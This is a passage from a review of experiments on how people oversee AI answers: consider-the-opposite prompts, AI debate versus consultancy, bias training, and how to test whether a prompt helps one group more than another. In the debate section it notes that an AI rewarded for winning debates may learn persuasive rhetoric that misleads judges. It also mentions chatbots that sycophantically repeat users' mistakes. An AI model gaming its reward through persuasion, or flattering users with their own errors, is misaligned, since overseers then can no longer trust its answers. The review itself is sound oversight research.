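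Chen and colleagues didn't test forcing, but the starting rates matter for anyone who plans to use it. If a prompt made both groups more suspicious, it would add to the tutors' needless rejections, which were already more frequent. If it made people rely entirely on their own judgement, the lay participants would have more to lose. Taking the AI away lowered their accuracy by 2.8 points and the tutors' by only 0.7, though this difference could be due to chance. Anyone who accepted all of the AI's verdicts would have been right 80% of the time, more often than either group.

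We also can't learn much about expertise by comparing tutors and lay participants who judge equally well. De Jong argues that a novice may benefit when a system withholds its suggestions, because she practises reasoning for herself, while an expert who can already evaluate the advice may find the delay tedious. He offers this as a question for research, not a result.

The medical experiments give some reason to doubt the first half of it, at least in the short run. Students who reflected without enough knowledge didn't diagnose more accurately, and a new recruit at the pension provider who has to answer before she sees the draft may just guess. The practice could still make her a better reviewer next year. But most experiments on AI advice last a single session, which is too short to detect either that benefit or the habituation de Jong warns about, when people see a prompt so often that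 they answer it without thinking.

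## What happens when human judges are shown the case against an AI's answer?

The prompts described so far mostly rely on the overseer to find reasons against an AI's answer, which works only if she knows enough to find them. That becomes less likely as AI systems come to know more than the people who check them.

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal is debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and others suggested it in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

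Debate works like "consider the opposite", except that an adviser supplies the reasons against the answer the judge favours. She still has to weigh those reasons, but she can't mistake her own difficulty in thinking of objections for a sign that there are none. But she now depends on the quality of the adviser's arguments, and she could give up a right answer after hearing a clever argument for a wrong one.

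Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories that only the advisers could read, though the advisers could show them short quotations. The single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 played the advisers, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two.

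*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who decides whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The pension reviewer is in one every day. In the usual comparison with debate, the consultant AI must defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas nobody orders the reviewer's AI to defend the wrong pension age. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats this forced dishonesty as a weakness of the comparison, because it makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy, a tougher version, the AI argues for whichever answer it selects.

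### When the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy in two experiments and told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, questioned an older OpenAI model, and then gave a final probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer.

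Reading both arguments made people follow the model less. The researchers measured this in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero and equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. People who had read the arguments moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for those who had not. Those shifts would take someone from 50% to about 74% and 83%, respectively.

On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read the arguments were right more often, and the researchers found no matching loss on those it got right. However, this comparison was exploratory, as they hadn't planned it before seeing the data. Over all the questions, 73% of answers were right with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so even a 16-point gain on those would have raised overall accuracy by four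 points. Anyone who accepted every answer from the model would have been right 75% of the time.

The arguments also worsened people's Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Some versions double these figures, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable. The average score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them, a significant difference.

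Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't read the arguments mostly deferred to the model with confidence, and that this worked because the model was usually right. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the Brier score also penalizes overconfidence. If an AI is right three times in four, someone who gives all its answers the same confidence scores best at 75%. Any higher confidence loses more on the wrong answers than it gains on the right ones. So the arguments may also have made some people doubt correct answers they had no other reason to doubt.

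The transcripts partly show how people avoided the model's mistakes. Of the 192 questions it had got wrong, people answered 72 correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, people noticed that it contradicted itself, worked out the answer from the information it gave, or did both. A more capable AI would probably contradict itself less often, so these judges would lose one of their few ways to spot its mistakes.

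### Research questions written by the AI

The second experiment gave people far more time and let them use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a checklist of things to look up, which the same model had written for each question. For a Lojban translation, the checklist might start with the exact meaning of a key word.

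The lists didn't help. People who had them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people who didn't. The researchers recruited participants in two waves. In the first, people with lists did significantly worse (72% against 74%), but in the second they did no worse (75% against 74%).

The researchers had been unhappy with their first instructions and changed several things at once in the second wave. They paid a $15 bonus for almost every right answer and explicitly allowed people to spend more than 20 minutes. They also stopped asking those who finished early to check other claims in the AI's answer. Any of these changes might have made people research more carefully, whether or not they had a list.

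The first wave is too weak to cite as a case of backfire. The loss was about one question in 48, and it appeared only in a split of the data that the researchers had planned as exploratory. The second wave had just 39 people, so it may have missed a loss of the same size. A small harm is still possible, because a planned secondary analysis of everyone found that people with lists moved slightly less towards the right answers, but that difference came from the first wave.

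Another exploratory result suggests how a list might do harm. People with lists moved towards the AI's wrong answers as much as everyone else, but moved less towards its right ones. This looks more like the noise that comes from searching without knowing what to look for than like greater suspicion, which should make people move less towards both. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful.

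More worryingly for oversight, people in both groups became surer of the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and people who checked those may have taken each one as support for the conclusion. The pension reviewer who confirms the scheme's name, form number and deadline in a draft may then trust the pension age it gives more, though she has learned nothing about that age.

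### One adviser or two

None of this shows whether opposing arguments work better for some people than for others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited judges with differing beliefs, 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false, before and after three rounds of discussion with either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. The single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half of the time.

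People with mainstream views could still get answers wrong. For instance, someone who believes firmly in masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The two groups started with similar accuracy. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's counts of sessions.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after one adviser | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
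| Accuracy before and after a debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Sided with the single adviser when it was right | 86% | 82% |
| Sided with the single adviser when it was wrong | 71% | 53% |

Both groups of judges gained about seven points when they saw a debate, but a single adviser arguing one side helped one group and harmed the other. That split may be due to chance, because a test of whether the groups responded differently was not significant.

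The mainstream judges seem to have become less accurate because they agreed with the adviser more often, especially when it was wrong. Perhaps people who doubt official accounts of a disease are also slower to believe a confident AI, though the experiment can't show why the sceptics resisted the adviser.

Debate helped the mainstream judges keep answers that were already right. With one adviser, they went from right to wrong in 23% of sessions. With a debate, which adds a second adviser, they did so in only 9%. They went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions either way, so the second adviser didn't help them correct more mistakes.

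How far this applies to real oversight depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose judges kept siding with a single adviser at the rates in the table. If the adviser were right more than about four times in five, the mainstream judges would be more accurate than the sceptics, because they agree more readily and the adviser would usually be right. If it were right three times in four, both groups would be about as accurate as they were with the debate, at 72% and 73%. This is rough arithmetic, since people might treat a better adviser differently. But it suggests why Rahman and colleagues found a clear advantage for two-sided arguments over a single adviser that was wrong half the time, while Recchia and colleagues found no reliable overall gain over one that was right 75% of the time.

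A newer experiment used stronger advisers and less familiar topics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Questioning a single adviser left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

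This result is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. After the advice, the two groups were nine points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance with fewer than 100 people in each. The effect was in the same direction as in the earlier experiment, but its size is still uncertain.

### Two suggestions from the same AI

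Showing the overseer the AI's second choice next to its first is quicker than debate, which needs two advisers and takes time to read. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, where a human check should help most. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. For each one, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, and then gave their own.

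People who worked with the suggestions got 38.3% of the questions right, against 28.4% for people who worked without them. Almost all of the reliable gain came from questions where the model's main answer was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions, but by only 5.3 points where the main answer was wrong, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

On those questions, people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because they had picked the second suggestion and it was correct. People who rejected the AI's suggestions did only slightly better, at 29%. Many people therefore couldn't have found the right answer anyway, and blind trust explains only some of the mistakes.

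A second suggestion is a weaker remedy than an opponent who argues against the first, because its explanation supports another answer without pointing out what is wrong with the first. Xu and colleagues also noticed that on some questions people seemed to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. If neither was right, the pair could mislead people much as a medical checklist does when it omits the patient's disease. For the pension reviewer, a draft with two possible ages might be less useful than one with a note explaining why the first age could be out of date.

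### When one side sounds better

With a real opponent there is a different risk, that the judge may reward the better performance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Each of 369 people read one debate in which two AI advisers accused different suspects, and then chose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a rhetorical device, such as repeatedly returning to facts stated at the start, relying on a logical fallacy, using professional jargon, or arguing at greater length.

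The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices were similar, but none was significant separately, so we can't tell which of them work. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge without putting another off, so the shift might be smaller in ordinary debates, where nobody has selected the rhetoric for its effect.

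Rhetoric of this kind doesn't always make judges less accurate. The researchers gave it to the truthful side as often as to the other, and when the truthful side used it, it pushed people towards the right verdict. But if developers train an AI by rewarding it for winning debates, it may learn whatever style wins them, and judges' verdicts will then be a less reliable guide to which side was right.

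Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. Some stories were much harder than others, so differences in difficulty could explain at least part of the gap.

Noticing the rhetoric didn't make people more accurate. Those who correctly identified which side had used a rhetorical device voted for that side less often than others did (48% against 63%), but they named the right culprit about as often (52% against 51%). They may have trusted a slick argument less whether or not it was true. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so people may also have disbelieved a side first and then called it biased.

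### Which experiments compared people?

All of these experiments report averages, but only some of them also tested whether the effect depended on the person.

| Experiment | Comparison between people |
|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | None for the effect of the arguments. People who scored higher on tests of numeracy and syllogisms tended to be slightly more accurate |
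| Recchia and colleagues, research lists | None. They adjusted for experience of the subjects, and the two waves differed in pay and instructions |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream and sceptical judges. The difference in effect was not significant |
| Carro and colleagues | Judges with low and high initial confidence. The less confident gained about four points more, which was not significant |
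| Xu and colleagues | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Self-reported expertise, in an exploratory analysis. It gave no consistent protection against rhetoric |

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that asking people about their background is a poor way to pick better judges. People who said they knew the rhetorical device in their debate were just as likely as those who didn't to side with whoever used it. Those who said they were very familiar with detective stories named the right culprit 42% of the time, against 58% for those who weren't. That difference was barely significant and was one of many comparisons, so it may well be a fluke. All of these measures were self-reports, and a test of actual skill might give a different result.

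Such comparisons might find little for another reason. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the 48 questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, almost exactly the same as the people who saw one, but their scores were far more spread out. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw an AI answer, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores among the 106 varied no more than luck alone could explain.

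Ten people are too few to prove much. But if seeing the AI's answer first moves nearly everyone's accuracy towards the AI's, it hides the differences between good and bad judges. In a study that shows everyone the answer at the start, a prompt could then seem to affect people equally, even though the good judges might have used it well if they had formed their own view first.

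## Does bias training make evaluators more accurate or only more suspicious?

Unlike a prompt, training comes before the judgement, so it only works if the reviewer retains some knowledge or habit from it. Suppose the pension provider replaces the box on the reviewer's screen with a half-day course on automation bias. If the course works, she will catch more wrong drafts for months without a reminder. But if she only learns to distrust drafts, she will distrust every draft, including the correct ones, and the provider can't remove that distrust the way it removed the box.

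### Managers who learned to spread their marks

Industrial psychologists encountered this problem decades ago with managers who rated their staff. Managers often give nearly everyone high marks (leniency). They also let their view of one trait affect how they rate the others (halo), so a friendly employee gets high marks for punctuality too. Rater-error training teaches people about these patterns and how to avoid them. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that trained raters showed less leniency and halo but were also less accurate.

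The usual explanation is that the trainees swapped one response habit for another. They had learned that good ratings are supposed to be lower on average and to differ from one quality to the next, and anyone can produce that pattern without observing people more closely. Suppose an employee deserves 6, 6 and 5 out of 7 for three skills. An untrained manager gives her three sixes and is off by one point in total. A trained manager remembers that good raters vary their marks and gives her 6, 4 and 3. His ratings show less halo and less leniency, but they are off by four points.

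Error training may not usually reduce accuracy. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* concludes from earlier research that such training reduces the familiar errors but has almost no effect on accuracy. Still, anyone who measured only leniency and halo would have called the training a success. The pension provider would make the same mistake if it judged its course by how many more drafts the reviewer sends back.

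Psychologists developed frame-of-reference training in response to these results. Trainees learn what counts as good, average and poor performance on each quality they will rate. They then rate practice examples, compare their marks with the correct ones, and discuss the differences. The trainers don't tell them how to spread their marks, so a rater who sees three excellent performances can give three excellent marks.

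*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the research on four kinds of rater training and assessed accuracy separately from halo and leniency. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a shared standard, improves accuracy. One proposed reason is that the standard helps raters organize what they see. In an experiment with 174 people, reported in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, Woehr (1994) predicted that trained raters would remember more of what people had actually done, and found that they rated more accurately.

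Practice may improve raters' accuracy more than instruction does. In a later experiment with a stricter control group, making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching the standards made raters agree with one another more but didn't add to their accuracy. AI developers who judge raters by how often they agree could therefore be misled, because raters who have learned the same mistaken standard will also agree.

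### Games against fake news

Misinformation researchers have since had a similar dispute. In *Bad News*, a free browser game, players spend about 15 minutes spreading false stories to gain followers and learn six manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. The designers call this inoculation because a small dose of misinformation is meant to protect people against misinformation they encounter later. Early studies reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game.

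Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of those studies, covering *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. Their measure of how well people told true headlines from false ones was, in effect, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Rating every headline one point lower leaves this figure unchanged because the headlines stay in the same order, so the measure separates better judgement from greater suspicion.

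When true and false headlines were comparable, the games didn't improve players' ability to tell them apart (discrimination), but made players more likely to call any headline false. In one experiment, discrimination went from 0.75 to 0.78, a difference that could be due to chance, while suspicion, measured separately on a scale from −1 to +1, rose clearly from 0.21 to 0.36. With a second set of headlines that people found easier to judge, neither measure changed much. So the game seems to make people more suspicious mainly of headlines they are unsure about.

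An independent test supports this. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams each repeated an experiment by Basol and others, but with 24 false tweets and 8 true ones instead of 18 and 3. There were 353 participants in all. Among people who played *Bad News*, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, as the original study would predict, but belief in the true tweets also fell, by 0.51. People who played Tetris instead showed no such drop in either. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, but there was no sign of this difference across all four teams.

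The largest apparent success came from India, where Iyengar and others (2023) tested 1,002 people and found that discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

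They suggest that the game might fail because players practise spotting false news but not recognising true news, and because reputable newspapers also use emotional language and cover politics in a polarised way. A reviewer who learns that AI models make mistakes in a fluent, confident style has the same problem, since the models write correct answers in that style too.

The games' designers have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants in total. They used the same kind of method as their critics and found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

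That is a serious answer, and it should shift opinion towards the games. The main reason for doubt is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*. If the group's fake headlines contain unusually obvious signs of manipulation, players could get better at spotting those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Tests by outsiders are less favourable, though smaller. It is still uncertain whether the games improve judgement, and the early finding that belief in fake news drops can't settle the question.

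### Practice with feedback

As in performance appraisal, feedback seems to help. Leder and others (2024) added feedback exercises to the game *Bad News*. According to figures that Seabrooke and colleagues compiled, discrimination improved by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations in three of these experiments, and the smaller gains are close to zero. But in the one experiment that compared the game with and without feedback, players who got feedback shifted less towards calling everything false (0.16 against 0.35).

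Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, trained people to judge headlines without giving them rules or advice on what to look for. Participants studied headlines labelled true or false, then classified others and learned immediately whether they were right. They had 64 headlines to learn from. The researchers reasoned that people already judge news fairly well but seldom by rules they can state. In an earlier study, participants reported using such a rule for only 6% of headlines.

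The training improved discrimination in two of three preregistered experiments, with 1,135 participants in all. The evidence was weak in the first experiment and strong in the third. In the second, the researchers awarded badges for good performance while the headlines got harder, and the benefit shrank. They suspect that people became discouraged as they watched their scores fall, so they put the hard headlines first in the third experiment. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, but a course for evaluators could easily have the same problem.

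*Debiasing Decisions* reports that a single instructional game or video about general biases produced large, lasting reductions in bias, including on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered. This is the best evidence against dismissing all bias training. However, rater-error training also reduced the biases it targeted, so before using such a course for evaluators, an employer would want to know how it affects their judgements of correct outputs.

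### Training people to check AI answers

Few experiments seem to have trained people to check AI outputs, and two of the most informative ones used school students, not professional evaluators.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their final school year. Each student read one of two texts, assigned at random. One took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other was only a general introduction. The students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one. The last row of the table can be derived from the other two.

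| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 57% | 63% |

The small drop in overreliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. If the students behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, those who read the full text would make the correct decision 62% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. The students who read the full text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so asking them about the training would have been a poor way to judge its effect.

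Students who took longer over a decision weren't more discerning either. Those who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right answers also rejected more of them. These are only correlations, and 36 students are too few to rely on. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so a short text can sometimes work.

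A longer course with practice had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. The workshop covered how language models fail, and the pupils practised judging and improving questions to a chatbot. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, but half of the suggestions left out information it needed.

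Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, while untrained pupils accepted 66.7%. The gap was smaller for complete questions (74.4% against 79.2%). When they accepted an incomplete question, trained pupils were about twice as likely as untrained pupils to ask a follow-up. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the question had been complete, as they should have. Trained pupils scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

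The trained pupils' performance looks more like better judgement than general suspicion, but the direct test was inconclusive. Sensitivity to the difference between complete and incomplete questions was 0.53 in the trained group and 0.28 in the untrained group, a gap that could be due to chance. Whole classes attended or missed the workshop depending on their timetables, so the trained pupils may also have been better at science to begin with.

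Untrained pupils scored about four points lower when they replaced a good question from the machine with their own than when they accepted it. Trained pupils showed no such drop. This suggests that practice made rejecting the machine's question less harmful because pupils knew how to write a better one. The same is probably true of a reviewer who rejects a draft and has to correct it herself.

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without university degrees. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT risky health questions without putting them off asking safer ones. This suggests people became selectively cautious about when to use the AI, but the trial measured only their intentions, not how well they checked answers.

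*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines chatbots that repeat users' mistakes back to them. Training users in how AI works and how to question it reduced this direct repetition but didn't keep their errors out of the AI's advice. A reviewer who misremembers a pension age and asks a chatbot to confirm it could still get the same wrong age back.

### Who learns from training?

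None of these AI studies shows which evaluators gain most. The only personal detail Clerc and colleagues collected was the pupils' school year, and pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking didn't predict how well they handled the chatbot.

The Communication Initiative, summarising one of the designers' own studies of *Bad News*, reports that the game helped most among people who had been most easily fooled beforehand. That would encourage anyone training weak evaluators, but the experiment had no control group, and people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next even if nothing has changed, partly because some of them were unlucky the first time. The critics' reanalysis of what appears to be the same experiment, with 1,216 players, found practically no average gain in discrimination (0.02 standard deviations).

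A better-supported candidate is the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in other people more readily than in oneself. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a questionnaire to measure it. People with high scores paid less attention to advice and improved less after training meant to reduce bias. The questionnaire measures something distinct from intelligence and decision-making ability, so an employer couldn't identify these people just by looking for its weakest staff.

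This result suggests that people with a large blind spot gained less from training, not that training harmed them. They probably gained less because someone who thinks a lesson on automation bias applies only to her colleagues has no reason to change how she works. Practice with feedback may suit her better, because she would see her own mistakes whether or not she believes she is biased, but this is a guess.

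## How can one tell whether a prompt affects two groups differently?

In a competition described in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then another 50 with it. The juniors' average score rose from 593 to 613, and the seniors' rose from 599 to 616. The juniors gained slightly more, but only the seniors' gain was statistically significant, so someone who looked only at significance would conclude that the AI helped experienced doctors and not beginners.

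A significant effect in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the effects differ, so researchers have to test the difference between the effects directly, which is called testing the interaction. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. (The standard error is roughly how far an estimate strays from the truth by chance, and an estimate at least about twice as large as its standard error counts as significant.) Only the first effect is significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. Dividing 15 by 14 gives a z-score of 1.1, far below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

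Even a large difference between two p-values can be due to chance. As Gelman points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), two identical experiments could easily produce p = 0.2 and p = 0.005, though most people would ignore the first result and consider the second very strong.

The mistake is common even in leading journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked 513 articles and found 157 in which researchers might have been tempted to make it. Of those, 79 contained the mistake. But in about a third of these cases, the missing test would clearly have supported the claim, so a paper that omits the test may still be right.

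The pension provider could test the interaction by fitting this equation to its reviewers' results:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × prompt + *c* × senior + *d* × prompt × senior

Here "prompt" is 1 for reviewers who get the box and 0 for the rest, and "senior" is 1 for senior staff and 0 for juniors. The prompt's effect is *b* for juniors and *b* + *d* for seniors, where *d* is the interaction, so *b* isn't the average effect, although people often read it that way. If *b* is 8 and *d* is −8, the box has no effect on seniors, but a careless writer might report that it works for everyone and best for juniors.

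### Two published tables

When a paper omits the interaction test, readers can often approximate it from the published figures. Medical reviewers do this too, for example in *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing helped people more if they were high in need for cognition, but they tested each group separately. The table compares the two groups on meals where the AI was wrong. Its figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

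| Measure | Change with forcing, high group (points) | Change with forcing, low group (points) | Gap | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices right | +9 | +3 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Right ingredient | +21 | +17 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | −20 | −13 | 7 | 11 | 0.6 |

In the first row, each of the four percentages behind the gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap has a standard error of √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4. The low group's score with forcing is 6% in one of the paper's tables and 7% in another, and using 7% lowers z to about 1.25. This calculation treats the four percentages as independent, although many participants tried both kinds of design. Working backwards from the paper's own test statistics gives almost the same z-scores.

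None of the gaps is significant. For fully correct answers, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point larger gain in the high group to a slightly larger gain in the low group. Forcing may well suit people who enjoy thinking, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, a significant difference. For sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points and not significant. The two advantages differ by 10.5 points, with a standard error of about 6.3 points, since each of the four accuracy figures comes from between 216 and 232 sessions and has a standard error of about 3 points. This gives a z of about 1.7 (p ≈ 0.10).

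Even that is probably too generous, because it treats all 896 sessions as if they came from different people. They came from 68 judges, and repeated sessions with the same judge usually add less information than sessions with new judges. The paper's interaction test accounts for the repeated sessions and gives p = 0.13. It compares odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the raw figures, debate multiplied mainstream judges' odds by about 1.9 and sceptics' by about 1.2, compared with a single adviser. After adjustment, the ratio between these two effects was 1.55 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74), where 1 would mean no difference.

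Debate also explains little of the gap, since the two groups ended only 2.1 points apart after it. If the difference is real, it is mainly in how the groups handled a single adviser.

### How many people does the test need?

Neither study was large enough to show whether a prompt affects two groups differently. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman explains why such differences, called interactions, are hard to detect.

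Suppose *N* people divide evenly into two groups, such as seniors and juniors, and half of each group gets a prompt. If scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the estimate of the prompt's average effect comes from comparing two halves of the sample and has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*N*. The interaction is the difference between the prompt's effects on the two groups. Its estimate comes from comparing four quarters of the sample and has a standard error of 4*σ*/√*N*, twice as large. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations therefore requires (2 × 2.8 / 0.4)² = 196 people.

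Suppose the effect is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The average is still 0.4, but the interaction is only 0.2. Because the interaction is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it, or about 3,100. The table shows how the required sample size changes when the groups differ more.

| Effect in each group (standard deviations) | People needed to detect the average effect | People needed to detect the difference |
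|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 196 | 3,136 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 196 | 196 |
| 0.6 and −0.2 | 784 | 196 |

The factor of sixteen is thus a default for prompts that help everyone to a similar degree. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction. A prompt that helps one group and harms the other produces a large interaction, which is easier to detect. But detecting the interaction doesn't establish that the prompt harms the second group. In the last row, confirming that the second group's effect of −0.2 is below zero would take 784 people in that group alone.

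A small study can also mislead when it detects a difference. With 196 people, researchers would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference in the first row. If they did detect it, their estimate would be more than three times too large on average, because only an exaggerated estimate could be statistically significant in a study that small.

Researchers need fewer people if they test each person both with and without the prompt. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, detecting the average effect of 0.4 requires 49 people and detecting the interaction of 0.2 requires 784. This works only if the prompt's effect doesn't carry over, but a reviewer who has spent a morning listing reasons may keep doing so in her head after the prompt is removed. Unequal groups increase the number of people needed. If only one reviewer in ten is senior, the provider needs nearly three times as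 many people as it would with an even split.

### Points or odds?

Suppose a prompt raises juniors' accuracy from 50% to 60% and seniors' from 85% to 90%. Juniors gained more in percentage points, 10 against 5. But the prompt removed a fifth of the juniors' mistakes and a third of the seniors'. Seniors also gained slightly more in log-odds, 0.46 against 0.41. Logistic regression, which researchers use to analyse right and wrong answers, measures effects in log-odds, and those who use it often don't consider that another scale could change which group appears to benefit more.

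Both scales are valid, but they suit different questions. An employer who wants to know how many customers will get a wrong pension age should use percentage points, because ten more correct judgements per hundred prevent more mistakes than five. A psychologist who wants to know whether a prompt affects people's thinking differently has a harder choice, because a 5-point gain may take more improvement when someone is already right 85% of the time. Either way, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

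If a difference between two groups in a prompt's effect disappears on another reasonable scale, it is weak evidence that the prompt suits some people better. But if accuracy rises in one group and falls in the other, it does so whether it is measured in percentage points, odds or log-odds.

### When a noisy test forms the groups

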